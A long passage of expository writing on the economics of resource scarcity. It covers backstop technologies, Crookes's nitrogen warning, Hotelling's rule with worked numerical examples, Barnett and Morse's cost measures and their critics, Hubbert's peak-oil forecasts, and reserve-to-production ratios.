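Economists call this kind of substitute a backstop technology. It is available in very large amounts at a roughly constant cost, so it caps the price of the scarce resource it replaces. William Nordhaus introduced the term in *The Allocation of Energy Resources* (1973). His example was nuclear power from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. The backstop price later became a standard part of Harold Hotelling's model of exhaustible resources. Crookes had compared the cost of a substitute with that of a scarce resource 75 years before Nordhaus, when he put nitrate from the air at £5 a ton and Chilean nitrate at £7 10s.

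Breeder reactors have so far been too expensive for that role, while synthetic ammonia succeeded within about fifteen years of Crookes's address. Several conditions favoured ammonia. Nitrogen was free and practically unlimited. Chemists knew it could be fixed, since lightning and soil bacteria both fix it and Crookes had done so on a small scale. BASF had money from dyes, experience with catalysts and an existing market for fertiliser. The First World War then gave the German state a reason to pay for capacity that demand from farmers alone might have taken decades to justify.

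Chile's nitrate deposits also lasted long enough for synthetic ammonia production to spread. If Crookes's more pessimistic informants had been right, the good ore would have run out by about 1918, when ammonia plants were still rare outside Germany. Synthetic ammonia shifted part of the supply problem to fossil fuels, because its hydrogen came from coal and now comes mainly from natural gas. Factories can make hydrogen from water instead, usually at a higher cost. Cheap nitrogen also does not replace the other nutrients that crops need, such as phosphate, whose estimated reserves have changed greatly over the years.

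### Did the warning prevent the shortage?

In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton described self-defeating forecasts, which fail because people act on them. He noted that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes. Crookes's warning looks like a good example, since he said that hunger would come unless chemists fixed nitrogen, and then they did. But anyone whose prediction has failed can say that the warning worked, so accepting this about Crookes would require evidence that the shortage was otherwise coming and that his address motivated the people who prevented it.

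The evidence for a wheat shortage around 1931 is poor. The world had too much wheat that year, and prices had collapsed. Canada had about 25 million acres of wheat. Most of the growth had come in Manitoba and the North-West, where Crookes had reported 1.3 million acres in 1898. Earlier-ripening varieties had let farmers move north, and tractors were freeing land that had grown feed for horses. The United States was still exporting wheat. Farmers on the North American prairies used almost no synthetic nitrogen, so Crookes's date failed mainly because he had underestimated how much land was available for wheat. Lawes and Gilbert, whose yield figures he relied on, had not shared his alarm.

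His longer-term claim holds up much better. The fixed nitrogen available in 1898 could not have fed the world's present population on anything like present diets.

Crookes's warning reached people who worked on the electric arc. *Bread Supplied from the Atmosphere*, a magazine article of the period, repeats his estimates of 12 million tons of extra nitrate a year and a fifty-year supply. It features D. R. Lovejoy, who helped run an arc plant at Niagara from 1902 to 1904. The plant used the method and site that Crookes had recommended, but it failed commercially.

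The link between Crookes's address and Haber's work is weaker. Johnson calls the address a pivotal appeal and credits it with making the economic rewards clear. But he also shows that people had recognised the limits of South American nitrogen by the 1880s, and that the necessary theory of chemical equilibrium came from physical chemists with other interests. Haber began working on ammonia because an Austrian firm approached him, and returned to it because Nernst had embarrassed him. BASF could see the size of the nitrate market for itself. Crookes may have brought money and attention to the field sooner, but German chemists would probably have made ammonia at about the same time without him.

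## Prices as a measure of scarcity, from Hotelling to Barnett and Morse

Jevons and Crookes each compared an estimated stock with a rate of use. Twentieth-century economists mostly looked at prices instead. They reasoned that a material should get more expensive relative to other things as it becomes scarce, and that people can notice this without knowing how much is left. In *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931), the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how quickly the price should rise. He wanted a standard for judging conservationists' complaint that companies sold minerals too cheaply and used them up too fast.

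### The owner's choice

Suppose a mine owner can extract a ton of metal for $40 and sell it for $50. The $10 difference is the scarcity rent, which reflects the value of leaving the ton in the ground. If the owner sells today and invests the $10 at 5 percent interest, it will be worth $10.50 in a year. Leaving the metal in the ground is equally profitable only if the rent will also be $10.50 by then.

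If owners expect a higher rent than that, they hold metal back, which raises today's price and leaves more to sell next year. If they expect a lower one, they sell more now and today's price falls. They have no reason to shift sales between years only when the rent grows at the rate of interest. This is Hotelling's rule:

P(t) − C = R × (1 + r)^t

where P(t) is the price after t years, C is the extraction cost per ton (constant in this simple version), R is today's rent, and r is the interest rate. A rent of $10 at 5 percent becomes about $27 after 20 years.

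The price rises more slowly than the rent because C stays the same. In this example the price goes from $50 to about $67 in 20 years, or 1.4 percent a year. William Vickrey, an economist at Columbia University, made this point in a comment on *The Measurement of Change in Natural Resource Economic Scarcity* (Barnett, 1961). He thought the rent rarely made up more than 30 percent of the price of a finished mineral product. At 5 percent interest, the price would then rise by at most 1.5 percent a year, which is hard to detect amid a commodity market's booms and slumps.

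### Adding a backstop

If the metal has a backstop, as Chilean nitrate had in synthetic ammonia, buyers switch once the metal costs as much as the substitute. No owner can then earn more than the substitute's price minus the extraction cost. Today's rent must therefore be

R = (B − C) / (1 + r)^T

where B is the price of the substitute and T is the number of years until buyers switch. The price climbs from C + R today to B in year T and stays there. T depends on the stock, because owners want to have sold everything by the time the price stops rising.

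Suppose the substitute costs $80, the stock is 284 million tons, and buyers use 10 million tons a year at any price below $80. The stock then lasts 28.4 years, and today's rent is $10. In the table, one figure changes at a time.

| Change | Years until buyers switch | Rent today | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| The stock is twice as large | 56.8 | $2.50 | $42.50 |
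| The substitute costs $60, not $80 | 28.4 | $5.00 | $45.00 |
| The interest rate is 10 percent, not 5 | 28.4 | $2.70 | $42.70 |

A higher interest rate lowers today's price almost as much as doubling the stock would, even though the amount of metal in the ground is unchanged. News of a cheaper substitute also lowers the price. Vickrey concluded that when a rent departs from steady growth, owners have changed their expectations about interest rates, demand, substitutes or new deposits. He therefore thought it misleading to use price trends to measure how much of a resource is left.

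Differences in ore quality also affect how fast the price rises. Vickrey imagined a good ore that costs $2 a unit to process and a poor one that costs $4, with the good ore running out when the price is $5. The owner of the last good ore then earns a rent of $3, and the owner of the first poor ore earns $1. At 5 percent interest, the price rises by 15 cents a year just before the switch to poor ore and by 5 cents a year just after. The price therefore rises more slowly once miners turn to worse ore, the opposite of what most people would expect.

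If costs keep rising as miners go deeper, the rent can fall to zero. *On the empirical significance of the hotelling rule* (2009) describes this as economic exhaustion, when the next ton would cost more to extract than anyone will pay, much as Jevons expected of British coal.

### Barnett and Morse's test

Until the 1960s hardly anyone had checked whether resources were becoming more expensive. Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse did so for Resources for the Future, a research organisation in Washington. In a preliminary test using prices, published in 1961, Barnett found that the products of farms, mines, forests and fisheries had risen in price by about 10 percent between 1870 and 1956, relative to American wholesale prices in general. He thought this increase too small to mean much, since the relative price had moved that far almost twenty times during that period.

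Timber was different, because its relative price quadrupled. Gifford Pinchot, the first head of the US Forest Service, had warned in 1910 that the country was entering a timber famine that would damage every household. Barnett judged that Pinchot had been right about the price but wrong about the damage. Americans were using no more timber in the 1950s than at the turn of the century, even though the economy had grown far larger. Pinchot had expected railways to suffer badly because engineers had no good substitute for wooden sleepers, but the companies treated the sleepers with creosote, which made them last much longer.

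In *Scarcity and Growth*, Barnett and Morse (1963) relied mainly on a different measure, the labour and capital producers needed per unit of output. If people use the best land and ore first and then move to worse, this cost should rise. The period from 1870 to 1957 was a demanding test, since the American population grew fourfold, economic output twentyfold and mineral use fortyfold. In the figures below, from Krautkraemer (2005) in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity*, the 1929 cost equals 100.

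| Sector | Labour and capital per unit, 1870–1900 | Labour and capital per unit, 1957 | Labour per unit, 1870–1900 | Labour per unit, 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 132 | 66 | 151 | 53 |
| Minerals | 211 | 47 | 285 | 45 |
| Sawlogs | – | – | 59 | 90 |
| Economy outside these industries | 136 | 68 | 162 | 69 |

Costs fell by half in agriculture and by more than three-quarters in minerals, and fell in fishing too. They rose only in forestry, where a sawlog took about 50% more labour in 1957 than in the late nineteenth century, although all of that increase had occurred by 1919.

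Barnett and Morse also considered a weaker scarcity claim, that general progress might have lowered costs everywhere, but more slowly in industries that depend on nature. Minerals did not fit this claim either, since their costs fell faster than those in the rest of the economy. Agricultural costs fell only about as fast as costs elsewhere when they counted both labour and capital. The labour cost of sawlogs more than tripled relative to the rest of the economy.

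### Why costs fell

The classical argument for rising costs comes from the economist David Ricardo, who described farmers moving from good land to poorer land as the population grew. Barnett objected that the argument requires a fixed ranking of resources from good to bad, and people keep changing the ranking as they learn. They used copper and tin early, iron later and the light metals last, which is not their order of abundance. Some low-grade sources are also so large that their cost hardly rises with use. Barnett's examples included sea water as a source of magnesium and taconite, a hard rock, as a source of iron.

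Barnett and Morse attributed the fall in costs to several causes, including better extraction methods, discoveries, imports and substitution. In a chapter called *Mitigations of Scarcity in Complex Economies*, they pointed out that the usual models of scarcity produce rising costs only because their builders rule out such changes from the start, especially changes in technology. They also thought progress had become self-generating, so that new knowledge would keep arriving as people needed it. They had much less evidence for this claim about the future than for the past fall in costs, which was well supported.

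### The tests that followed

Barnett extended the American figures to 1970, added other countries, and got much the same result. Another update, *Increasing resource scarcity*, compared costs after 1957 with those of the original period and found that most resources were still becoming less scarce. Krautkraemer reports, however, that Hall and Hall (1984) found rising extraction costs for American coal and petroleum in the 1970s, while the cost of metals kept falling.

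Margaret Slade proposed in 1982 that prices follow a U-shape. Early on, better technology lowers the extraction cost faster than the rent rises, so the price falls. But the rent keeps growing and miners have to work poorer ore, so the price eventually rises. She fitted such curves to prices from 1870 to 1978 and found that many had passed their lowest point. Copper, iron, nickel, silver, tin, coal and natural gas all became more expensive over much of the period after 1945.

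The rise did not last. The table gives prices from Krautkraemer's paper, adjusted for inflation.

| Commodity | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 100 | 172 | 93 | 75 |
| Tin | 100 | 138 | 220 | 49 |
| Iron ore | 100 | 71 | 71 | 41 |
| Wheat | 100 | 78 | 86 | 53 |
| Petroleum (1970 = 100) | – | 100 | 320 | 117 |

Copper is an example of how producers avoided the rising part of Slade's curve. Companies began to dissolve the metal out of the ore with chemicals and recover it with an electric current, which let them skip the smelter. The process was so much cheaper that they could work very poor ore, including material earlier miners had discarded. Manufacturers also used less metal for each dollar of output. Slade's pattern was a fair reading of her data, but the last years of that data included the 1973 oil embargo and the price rises that followed.

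Economists have since assembled much longer records. Under standard theory, use of a nonrenewable resource should decline while its price rises. Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019), in *Non-renewable resources, technological change and endogenous growth*, started from the conflict between this theory and history. In later work they followed the main minerals and fuels from 1700 to 2018 and found roughly stable prices alongside an enormous increase in extraction. They explain that many metals are far more plentiful in low-grade rock than in high-grade ore, so each improvement in extraction opens up a larger amount than the one before. This makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

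In *From Boom to Bust*, which covers 40 commodities from 1900 to 2015, David Jacks (2019) found that the real prices of things people grow have tended to fall since 1950, while those of energy and minerals have tended to rise. This differs from the flat long-run trend partly because of the starting date. Prices were high in the late nineteenth century and low around 1950, so a series that begins in the mid-twentieth century looks more worrying. The starting year matters even more over short periods, such as the ten-year bet on the prices of five metals that the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made in 1980.

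### Why prices rarely follow Hotelling's rule

None of these records resembles a steady rise at the rate of interest. Kronenberg (2008) calls the simplest form of the rule, in which extraction costs nothing and everyone has perfect information, "clearly refuted by the empirical evidence". Krautkraemer (1998), in *Nonrenewable Resource Scarcity*, reviewed decades of research and found that the data often disagreed with more realistic versions too. He attributed this to exploration, uneven ore quality, technical progress and the need for capital investment.

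Exploration matters because the rule assumes that owners already know the size of the stock. In the example above, the discovery of a second stock of equal size would immediately cut the rent from $10 to $2.50. The rent would then take about 28 years to return to $10, growing at 5 percent a year. A few such discoveries in a century can cancel the upward trend, even if owners follow Hotelling's reasoning exactly between discoveries. A cheaper extraction method also lowers the price, by reducing C.

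Capital investment limits a mine owner's freedom to choose when to sell, which Hotelling's derivation assumes. A company that has paid for a shaft and a processing plant of a certain size cannot easily triple its sales this year or stop for ten years to wait for a better price. It usually runs the mine near capacity as long as the price covers its running costs. An owner who fears that a government will seize the mine has another reason to sell early.

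The scarcity rent may also be too small to matter much. In 2011, Rob Hart and Daniel Spiro questioned whether scarcity rents make up a large part of the market prices of oil and coal, and Giberson reported their argument with approval in *Hotelling Takedown*. If the rents are small, prices mostly reflect extraction costs, taxes and the balance of supply and demand in a given year, and Hotelling's rule explains little about them.

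Economists would prefer to test the rule on the rent itself, but companies seldom sell ore in the ground separately from the mine. Krautkraemer found that most studies that tried to reconstruct rents showed them falling. Timber was again the clearest exception, as the price of standing Douglas fir rose between 1940 and 1970.

### What if the owners do not know?

Richard Norgaard, an economist at Berkeley, argued that inferring scarcity from prices and costs was circular. He made the argument in *The Scarcity of Resource Economics* (Norgaard, 1986), and its best-known version appeared in 1990 in *Economic Indicators of Resource Scarcity*. If the owners of a resource know how scarce it is, prices and costs will reflect the scarcity, but an economist could then simply ask them. Otherwise, prices and costs may reflect only the owners' ignorance. To find out which is the case, the economist would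 already have to know how scarce the resource is.

He had evidence that some owners do not know. Barger and Schurr (1944) had found that American oil producers kept moving to newly discovered fields where each well yielded more than in the old ones, so they had not used the best deposits first. Costs might then fall because producers found good fields late, which cannot go on forever. An economist who assumed that producers had worked from best to worst would wrongly credit the whole fall to technology.

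One reply is that although no owner knows the world's whole stock, many know something about their own deposits, and those who judge badly lose money. Asking owners can't replace a price, because an owner may overstate a deposit to investors and understate it to the tax office, while a buyer who pays for a mine is risking money on it. This answers Norgaard's suggestion that prices are redundant, but it doesn't show that the owners' combined guess is any good, since they can all make the same mistake about a stock that none of them has measured.

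His argument also matters more for some uses of the record than for others. A low price is proof that a great deal of a resource is left only if its owners are well informed, but we can check whether a forecast of rising costs came true even if they aren't, because that depends only on whether buyers paid more.

Norgaard had more practical complaints about Barnett and Morse's measure, which counted the labour and capital of farms and mines but not the labour and capital behind the fuel, fertiliser and services they bought. When a farmer used ammonia from a Haber–Bosch plant to raise the harvest, the chemical company's work did not appear in the cost of the crop. Energy was a large part of what the measure left out. Krautkraemer cites estimates that American mines' output per unit of energy rose from 1919 to the mid-1950s, then fell to half its peak. Farm output per unit of energy fell from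 1910 to 1973.

Prices avoid this problem because they include the cost of everything a producer buys. Between 1900 and 1956 the relative price of minerals rose by about half, while the labour needed per unit fell by about four-fifths. Barnett suggested that purchased inputs might explain the difference. But almost all of the price increase came in a single step around the First World War, with no clear trend before or after, whereas gradual depletion would probably have produced a gradual rise. Barnett suspected that the step came from a change in how the mining industry was organised.

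Norgaard also objected to how economists treat substitution. If aluminium replaces copper in power lines, he argued, economists should have measured the scarcity of electrical conductors from the start, and the switch does not show whether the two metals together are becoming scarcer. He also asked what the new technology had cost. Barnett and Morse gave no figures for research spending and remarked in a footnote that research was enjoyable, so perhaps not all of it should count as a cost. Both points are fair, though the combined price of conductors would still have to rise to show that they were becoming scarcer.

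### Pollution, cartels and missing owners

A price can also mislead when it leaves out losses that other people bear. Farmers in the Aral Sea basin took so much river water for irrigation that the lake shrank and 20 of its 24 fish species disappeared, but the price of their crops included none of this loss. In 1967 the economist John Krutilla argued that landscapes and living systems would become relatively more valuable because technology is much worse at replacing them than at replacing materials.

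Barnett replied that the cost of controlling pollution was manageable. The United States was then spending about 2 percent of output on it, and he calculated that raising this to 3 percent by 2000 under a stricter policy would slow yearly growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That answers the objection for smoke and sewage, which companies and cities can pay to clean up, but not for the loss of species, which spending can't reverse. Krautkraemer concluded that materials had become less scarce and natural environments more so.

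Cartels push prices up. The real price of oil more than tripled between 1970 and 1980, largely because exporting countries restricted supply. Economists argue that buyers react to a high price whatever its cause. Oil consumption in North America and Europe fell in the early 1980s, and by 1995 the price was only 17 percent above its 1970 level. A cartel that sells less today also leaves more oil for later. Still, the 1980 price was poor evidence of how much oil was left in the ground.

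Hotelling's reasoning does not apply to a resource that has no owner. A mine owner waits for a better price only if the metal will still be there next year. In an open-access fishery, another boat can take any fish left in the sea, so the price covers little more than the cost of catching it. Most of the web text that AI developers collect has no market price. Economists largely accept that unowned resources are an exception. In *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (edited by Smith, 1979), Joseph Stiglitz defended markets for coal, oil and iron but said that air and water would inevitably need some government action.

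### How far a price series can be trusted

A long fall in a material's price is good evidence against a forecast that it would become more expensive over that period. The size of the fall is less certain, because it depends on how inflation is measured. A ton of copper is the same product as it was in 1900, but cars and refrigerators have improved, and statisticians find it hard to separate better quality from higher prices. If they overstate inflation by 1 percent a year, a real copper price that looks flat over a century has actually risen to 2.7 times its starting level.

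Prices barely reflect a shortage expected in the distant future. At 5 percent interest, a scarcity rent of $40 that owners expect to earn in a hundred years adds only about 30 cents to the price today. Vickrey illustrated this with a coal mine that Adam might have offered to his son Seth. Nobody could have worked it profitably for 6,000 years, so its price would have been far below the smallest coin. Future buyers cannot bid today, and Norgaard thought people using the rule had given too little thought to what future generations might be entitled to.

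Past prices are also a weak guide to how easily people will manage with less of a material. According to Stiglitz, a resource can threaten growth only if it is scarce relative to use, cannot be renewed or recycled, is essential to production, has no available or possible substitute, and leaves little room for more efficient use. Few materials meet all these conditions, but he warned that easy substitution now does not guarantee easy substitution later. Manufacturers first replace a metal in uses where an alternative works nearly as well, and its price may stay low for decades during this process. The remaining uses are those with no good alternative yet, and past prices contain very little information about them.

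## Hubbert's curve and the 1970 peak in American oil

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that American oil output would peak within about fifteen years and then decline. He presented the paper at a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in San Antonio, and it became the model for later peak oil forecasts. Like Jevons, Hubbert compared an estimated stock with its rate of use, but he wanted to know when output would start to fall. He did not use prices in his forecast.

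American oil output grew by 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930, and more slowly after that. Producers took 80 years to extract the first half of the oil produced by the end of 1955, and only 16 to extract the second.

### Counting rectangles

Hubbert's method rests on two premises.

1. The yearly output of a finite resource begins at zero and eventually returns to zero, after one or more peaks.
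2. On a graph of yearly output against time, the area under the curve equals the total amount extracted, so it cannot exceed the amount that people can recover.

That total, past and future output together, is the ultimately recoverable resource. Nobody can measure it until production ends, so forecasters have to estimate it. For the United States, Hubbert began with 110 billion barrels, which Lewis Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey had estimated for the country's land area. He raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved since Weeks's estimate, and added 20 billion for offshore oil. The result, 150 billion, was close to an independent estimate by another oil geologist, Wallace Pratt.

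Hubbert then drew future American output on a grid. Each rectangle was 1 billion barrels a year high and 25 years wide, so it represented 25 billion barrels. If total production was to be 150 billion barrels, the area under the curve had to equal six rectangles. Producers had already extracted 52.5 billion barrels, or 2.1 rectangles, which left 3.9. Output was about 2.4 billion barrels a year and still rising, so the peak had to be higher than that. But old oil fields decline slowly, so much of the remaining area had to lie under a long downward slope. Hubbert found it almost impossible to meet these conditions without drawing a peak at about 1965.

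By a rough calculation, if output rose to 2.7 billion barrels a year by 1965, about 72 billion barrels would be left, enough for a steady decline of nearly 4 percent a year. If it rose to 3 billion by 1975 instead, only about 43 billion would be left, and output would have to fall by about 7 percent a year.

Hubbert drew a second curve for a total of 200 billion barrels in case his first estimate of 150 billion was too low. The extra 50 billion barrels equaled the oil in eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field. Most of it fell under the downward slope of the curve, so the peak moved only to about 1970.

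Hubbert applied the same method to the world, with a total of 1,250 billion barrels and rectangles that each represented 250 billion. Producers had used much less of the world's stock, so he could have drawn very different curves. He assumed that output would peak at two and a half times its 1956 level, which put the peak at about 2000. World output had been growing by about 7 percent a year, fast enough to reach that level in 13 years. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* shows that output reached it by 1966 and kept growing, and that total extraction passed 1,250 billion barrels in 2011. These figures include some liquids from natural gas that Hubbert left out, but the amounts are far too small to explain the gap between his forecast and actual output.

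### The logistic curve

Many later accounts describe the 1956 forecast as a symmetrical bell curve. Hubbert actually drew it by hand, and Richard Duncan pointed out in a letter to the *Oil & Gas Journal*, *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*, that the American curve is not symmetrical. Hubbert adopted a formula in a 1962 report for the National Academy of Sciences. He used the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst had devised to describe population growth:

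P = aQ(1 − Q/U)

where P is output per year, Q is the amount extracted so far, U is the ultimately recoverable resource, and a is the rate at which Q grows at the very beginning. The equation combines two influences. Output rises with Q because a larger industry has more wells, pipelines and customers. It also depends on the fraction of the oil still in the ground, 1 − Q/U, which shrinks as extraction continues. Solving the equation gives the amount extracted by any year t:

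Q(t) = U / (1 + e^(−a(t − T)))

where T is the peak year. Output is highest when producers have extracted exactly half the total. Putting Q = U/2 into the first equation gives

Peak output = a × (U/2) × (1/2) = aU/4

With a growth rate of 6 percent and a total of 200 billion barrels, Hubbert's curve peaks at 0.06 × 200/4, or 3 billion barrels a year. Actual output in 1970 was 3.5 billion barrels, about 17 percent higher.

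### The peak of 1970

Hubbert's forecast seemed implausible in the early 1960s because the United States had so much spare capacity. The physicist Alfred Cavallo notes in *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) that American producers were pumping 7.1 million barrels a day and could have pumped another 3.6 million. State regulators, above all the Texas Railroad Commission, were limiting output to keep the price up. Richard Gonzalez, one of Hubbert's critics in the oil industry, cited a government estimate of 300 billion barrels for the total and thought even that might prove too low.

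Output then peaked in 1970. Three years later, Arab countries banned oil exports to the United States because of its support for Israel. American oil imports had nearly doubled by then. The world price quadrupled, and drivers queued for petrol. The embargo was a political decision, but it made Hubbert's warning seem urgent. By 1977, President Carter was telling Americans that oil and gas were running out. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) recounts how Hubbert's admirers came to call him a prophet and an oracle. After his death, the National Academy of Sciences described his theory as a "mathematical proof".

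Hubbert predicted about fifteen years in advance, against much expert opinion, that American oil output would start to fall around 1970. After the peak, output fell, with interruptions, for 38 years, even though the price of oil more than tripled in the 1970s. This was good evidence that a higher price could not quickly bring large amounts of new American oil to market.

However, Hubbert got the date right only in the higher of his two cases. His main estimate, 150 billion barrels, put the peak five years too early. He also got the height of the peak wrong, though Vaclav Smil remarks in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalyptic Thinking* (2020) that few people noticed, because the timing was enough to make Hubbert famous. Smil adds that American output in 2000 was 2.3 times Hubbert's forecast.

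That comparison must refer to the lower case, and it counts all American oil, including Alaska's. The higher case did much better for the contiguous 48 states, the area Hubbert had studied. A logistic curve with a total of 200 billion barrels, 6 percent growth and a peak in 1970 gives 174 billion barrels extracted by 2002 and output of 1.3 billion barrels that year. Cavallo puts the actual figures at about 170 billion and 1.76 billion. The curve was close on the amount extracted, but output had fallen more slowly than the curve implied.

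The total has since proved too low for the country as a whole. Deming puts total American output through 2021 at 239 billion barrels, and adding the U.S. Energy Information Administration's figures for 2022 to 2025 brings it to about 258 billion. Annual output passed its 1970 level in 2018, after new drilling methods ended the long decline.

### Fitting a curve to past output

In the 1962 report, Hubbert tried to avoid guessing the total by fitting a logistic curve to past output, which gave a total of 170 billion barrels and a growth rate of 6.87 percent. Cavallo repeated the exercise with the same data and tried totals from 150 billion to 600 billion barrels. All of them fitted almost equally well, with r², which equals 1 for a perfect fit, ranging only from 0.9946 to 0.9991.

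A curve with a larger total can match the same history if it has a slightly lower growth rate and a later peak. The curves separate clearly only near the peak, when a forecast is least useful. High values of r² are also easy to obtain, because the amount extracted so far can only increase, and many smooth rising curves will follow it closely. The best fit had a total of 150 billion barrels and a peak in 1964, but Cavallo thought the industry's spare capacity already ruled that out.

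Hubbert therefore still depended on outside estimates of the total, and these varied widely. Of 14 that he reviewed from 1956 to 1961, seven were between 145 and 200 billion barrels, three were between 200 and 300 billion, and four were higher. He also had other evidence for a low figure, because companies found about five large fields a year in the late 1940s but only about one a year in the 1950s.

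John Sterman and George Richardson got a more favourable result in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources* (1983). They built a computer model of the world oil industry and applied Hubbert's method to the figures it produced. The method could estimate the total accurately as early as twenty years before the peak, while estimates based on geological comparisons between regions were too high. The method can therefore work in an industry that behaves like their model, but this does not resolve Cavallo's difficulty with the real American data, which very different totals fitted about equally well.

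Cavallo calculated that even 350 billion barrels of easily accessible oil would have delayed the American peak only to 1982. As long as demand kept growing fast, a forecaster could be badly wrong about how much oil there was and still be roughly right about when output would peak.

### Import quotas and gas prices

Government policy also affected the date of the peak. In the late 1950s, oil companies could land foreign oil on the East Coast for 60 to 70 percent less than the price of American crude. American output stagnated while imports grew. In 1959, the Eisenhower administration imposed mandatory import quotas, and output began to rise again. Cavallo argues that without the quotas, output would effectively have peaked in 1957, with plenty of oil still in the ground. Kaufmann and Cleveland (2001), in *Oil Production in the Lower 48 States*, found that a model using oil prices, production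 costs and the Texas output limits accounted for most of the variation in output between 1938 and 1991. Production costs partly reflect depletion, so this result does not rule out geology as a cause, but it does mean that the curve reflected more than the amount of oil left.

Natural gas is a clearer example, because its peak depended heavily on a price that the government could change. In 1956 Hubbert forecast that American gas output would peak at about 1970, and he later moved the date to about 1976. Output did peak in the early 1970s, but federal regulators had held the price of gas sold across state lines far below that of oil, so producers had little reason to look for more. The price at the well rose nearly sixfold between 1973 and 1983. Output stabilised, and by 2005 it was about twice what Hubbert's model had forecast.

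### Illinois and Pennsylvania

Hubbert's paper contains a warning against drawing a production curve with a single peak. Prospectors in Illinois first looked for oil where rock was visible at the surface, but glacial deposits cover almost the whole state. They found most of the fields they could this way within about five years of 1905, and output declined for the next 25 years. In 1937, companies began exploring with the seismograph, which uses sound waves to map buried rock. Output reached a second peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first.

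Anyone who had fitted a bell curve to Illinois oil production in 1930 would have concluded that the state's oil was nearly finished. Hubbert knew this, and expected a third production cycle there to yield about as much oil as the state had already produced. Deming argues that this admission undermined the national forecast, because a forecaster who allows for several peaks cannot know that the next one is the last. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve*, however, the curve suits a region with many fields and a single continuous period of exploration, as the 48 states had, which explains why the method worked better for the country than for Illinois. But a new method can start another period of exploration.

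Pennsylvania's anthracite, a hard coal, followed a bell curve much more closely. According to the U.S. Geological Survey's *The Use of Historical Production Data to Predict Future Coal Production Rates*, output peaked at 99.7 million tons in 1917 and had fallen to 5 million or less by the 1990s. Miners had extracted 2.8 billion tons by the peak and 5.5 billion by 1995, so the peak came about halfway through cumulative production, as the logistic equation requires. Yet a substantial amount of anthracite was still in the ground.

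Peter McCabe attributed the decline to falling demand. In *Energy Resources* (1998), he argued more generally that fossil fuel output depends more on demand than on how much fuel exists. The Geological Survey gives more weight to mining conditions. Earlier miners had taken the thickest and most accessible coal, and folded rock and steep ground kept modern machinery out of what remained. The two explanations are compatible, since coal that is expensive to mine loses customers to other fuels sooner, as it did in Britain. But either could produce the same curve, so a bell curve is poor evidence that a resource is physically running out.

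### Which oil Hubbert counted

Hubbert's defenders say critics have judged him against a forecast he did not make. AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, stresses that he never said the United States was running out of oil. He expected other fossil fuels, and above all nuclear power, to make up for the decline. His totals excluded Alaska and covered only the crude oil that companies could recover with the methods then in use, which left about two-thirds of the oil underground.

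Hubbert also counted oil shale separately and put the American supply at about 1,000 billion barrels, far more than his estimate for crude oil. This is a weaker defence of his forecast than it appears, because the recovery in production after 2008 came mostly from liquid oil trapped in dense rock, which companies reached by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. Oil shale instead contains solid organic matter that producers must heat to turn into oil. Hubbert had not put the trapped liquid oil in a separate category, and the methods of 1956 could not extract it.

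Hubbert expected better extraction methods to raise the share of oil that companies recovered, but too slowly to change the peak date within the next 10 or 15 years. He thought they would more probably slow the decline afterwards. Cavallo supports this reasoning. Much of the oil that companies later added to their reserve estimates for old American fields came out slowly, and they could not yet reach the oil under the deep Gulf of Mexico, so neither source could have done much to delay a peak around 1970.

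Hubbert's forecast for the United States assumed that existing methods would remain a reasonable guide for only about fifteen years. His world forecast needed that assumption to hold for more than forty years, and it also required a reliable estimate of the oil in regions that companies had barely explored. Weeks had estimated 155 billion barrels for the Middle East only a few years earlier, and new discoveries had already led Hubbert to raise that figure to 375 billion. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère still used bell curves in 1998 to forecast a world peak soon after 2000.

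## Reserve-to-production ratios and The Limits to Growth

Hubbert needed an estimate of all the oil that companies would ever extract. The reserve-to-production ratio, reserves divided by annual output, is much easier to calculate. At the start of 1998, the world had 1,020 billion barrels of proved oil reserves and was extracting about 65 million barrels a day. Henry Linden of the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the ratio as 43 years in *Flaws seen in resource models behind crisis forecasts for oil supply, price* (1998).

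Deming's *Oil* (2000) reports Peter McCabe's finding that from about 1915 to 1995, American crude oil reserves always stayed between 10 and 18 years of current consumption. People often read such a ratio as a countdown, but McCabe compared reserves to the food in a pantry or warehouse, which the owner keeps restocking.

### Why the ratio stays level

Proving ore decades ahead is expensive. At 5 percent interest, a company that spends a dollar on drilling must earn back $1.63 if it sells the ore in 10 years, but about $7 if it sells in 40. Companies therefore prove only enough ore to justify building a mine and satisfy their lenders. As output grows, they need a larger inventory, so they prove more.

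The accounting is simple:

Reserves next year = reserves this year − output + additions

Additions to reserves over a period equal the change in reserves plus the output. The table shows this calculation for copper and oil. Linden estimated that oil reserves had grown by about 400 billion barrels since the energy crisis of the 1970s, and that output over the same period was roughly 500 billion barrels.

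| | Reserves at start | Output | Additions | Reserves at end | Added per unit extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 1970–2024 (million tons) | 280 | 712 | 1,412 | 980 | 2.0 |
| Oil, energy crisis to start of 1998 (billion barrels) | about 620 | about 500 | about 900 | 1,020 | 1.8 |

When output is growing, companies must add more to reserves than they extract to keep the ratio level. If the ratio is k years and output grows at a yearly rate g, they must add 1 + gk units for every unit they extract. With a ratio of 43 years and growth of 2 percent, that is 1.86 units, close to what both industries achieved.

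### Where the additions come from

Vincent McKelvey, who directed the US Geological Survey in the 1970s, devised a diagram that the Survey still uses in a revised form. A rectangle represents the whole resource, with deposits that geologists have measured on the left and those they only suspect on the right. The most profitable deposits are at the top and the least profitable at the bottom, so reserves are in the top left corner. Exploration moves material to the left, and a higher price or a cheaper method moves it up. A fall in price moves it down, so reserves can shrink even if nobody mines anything.

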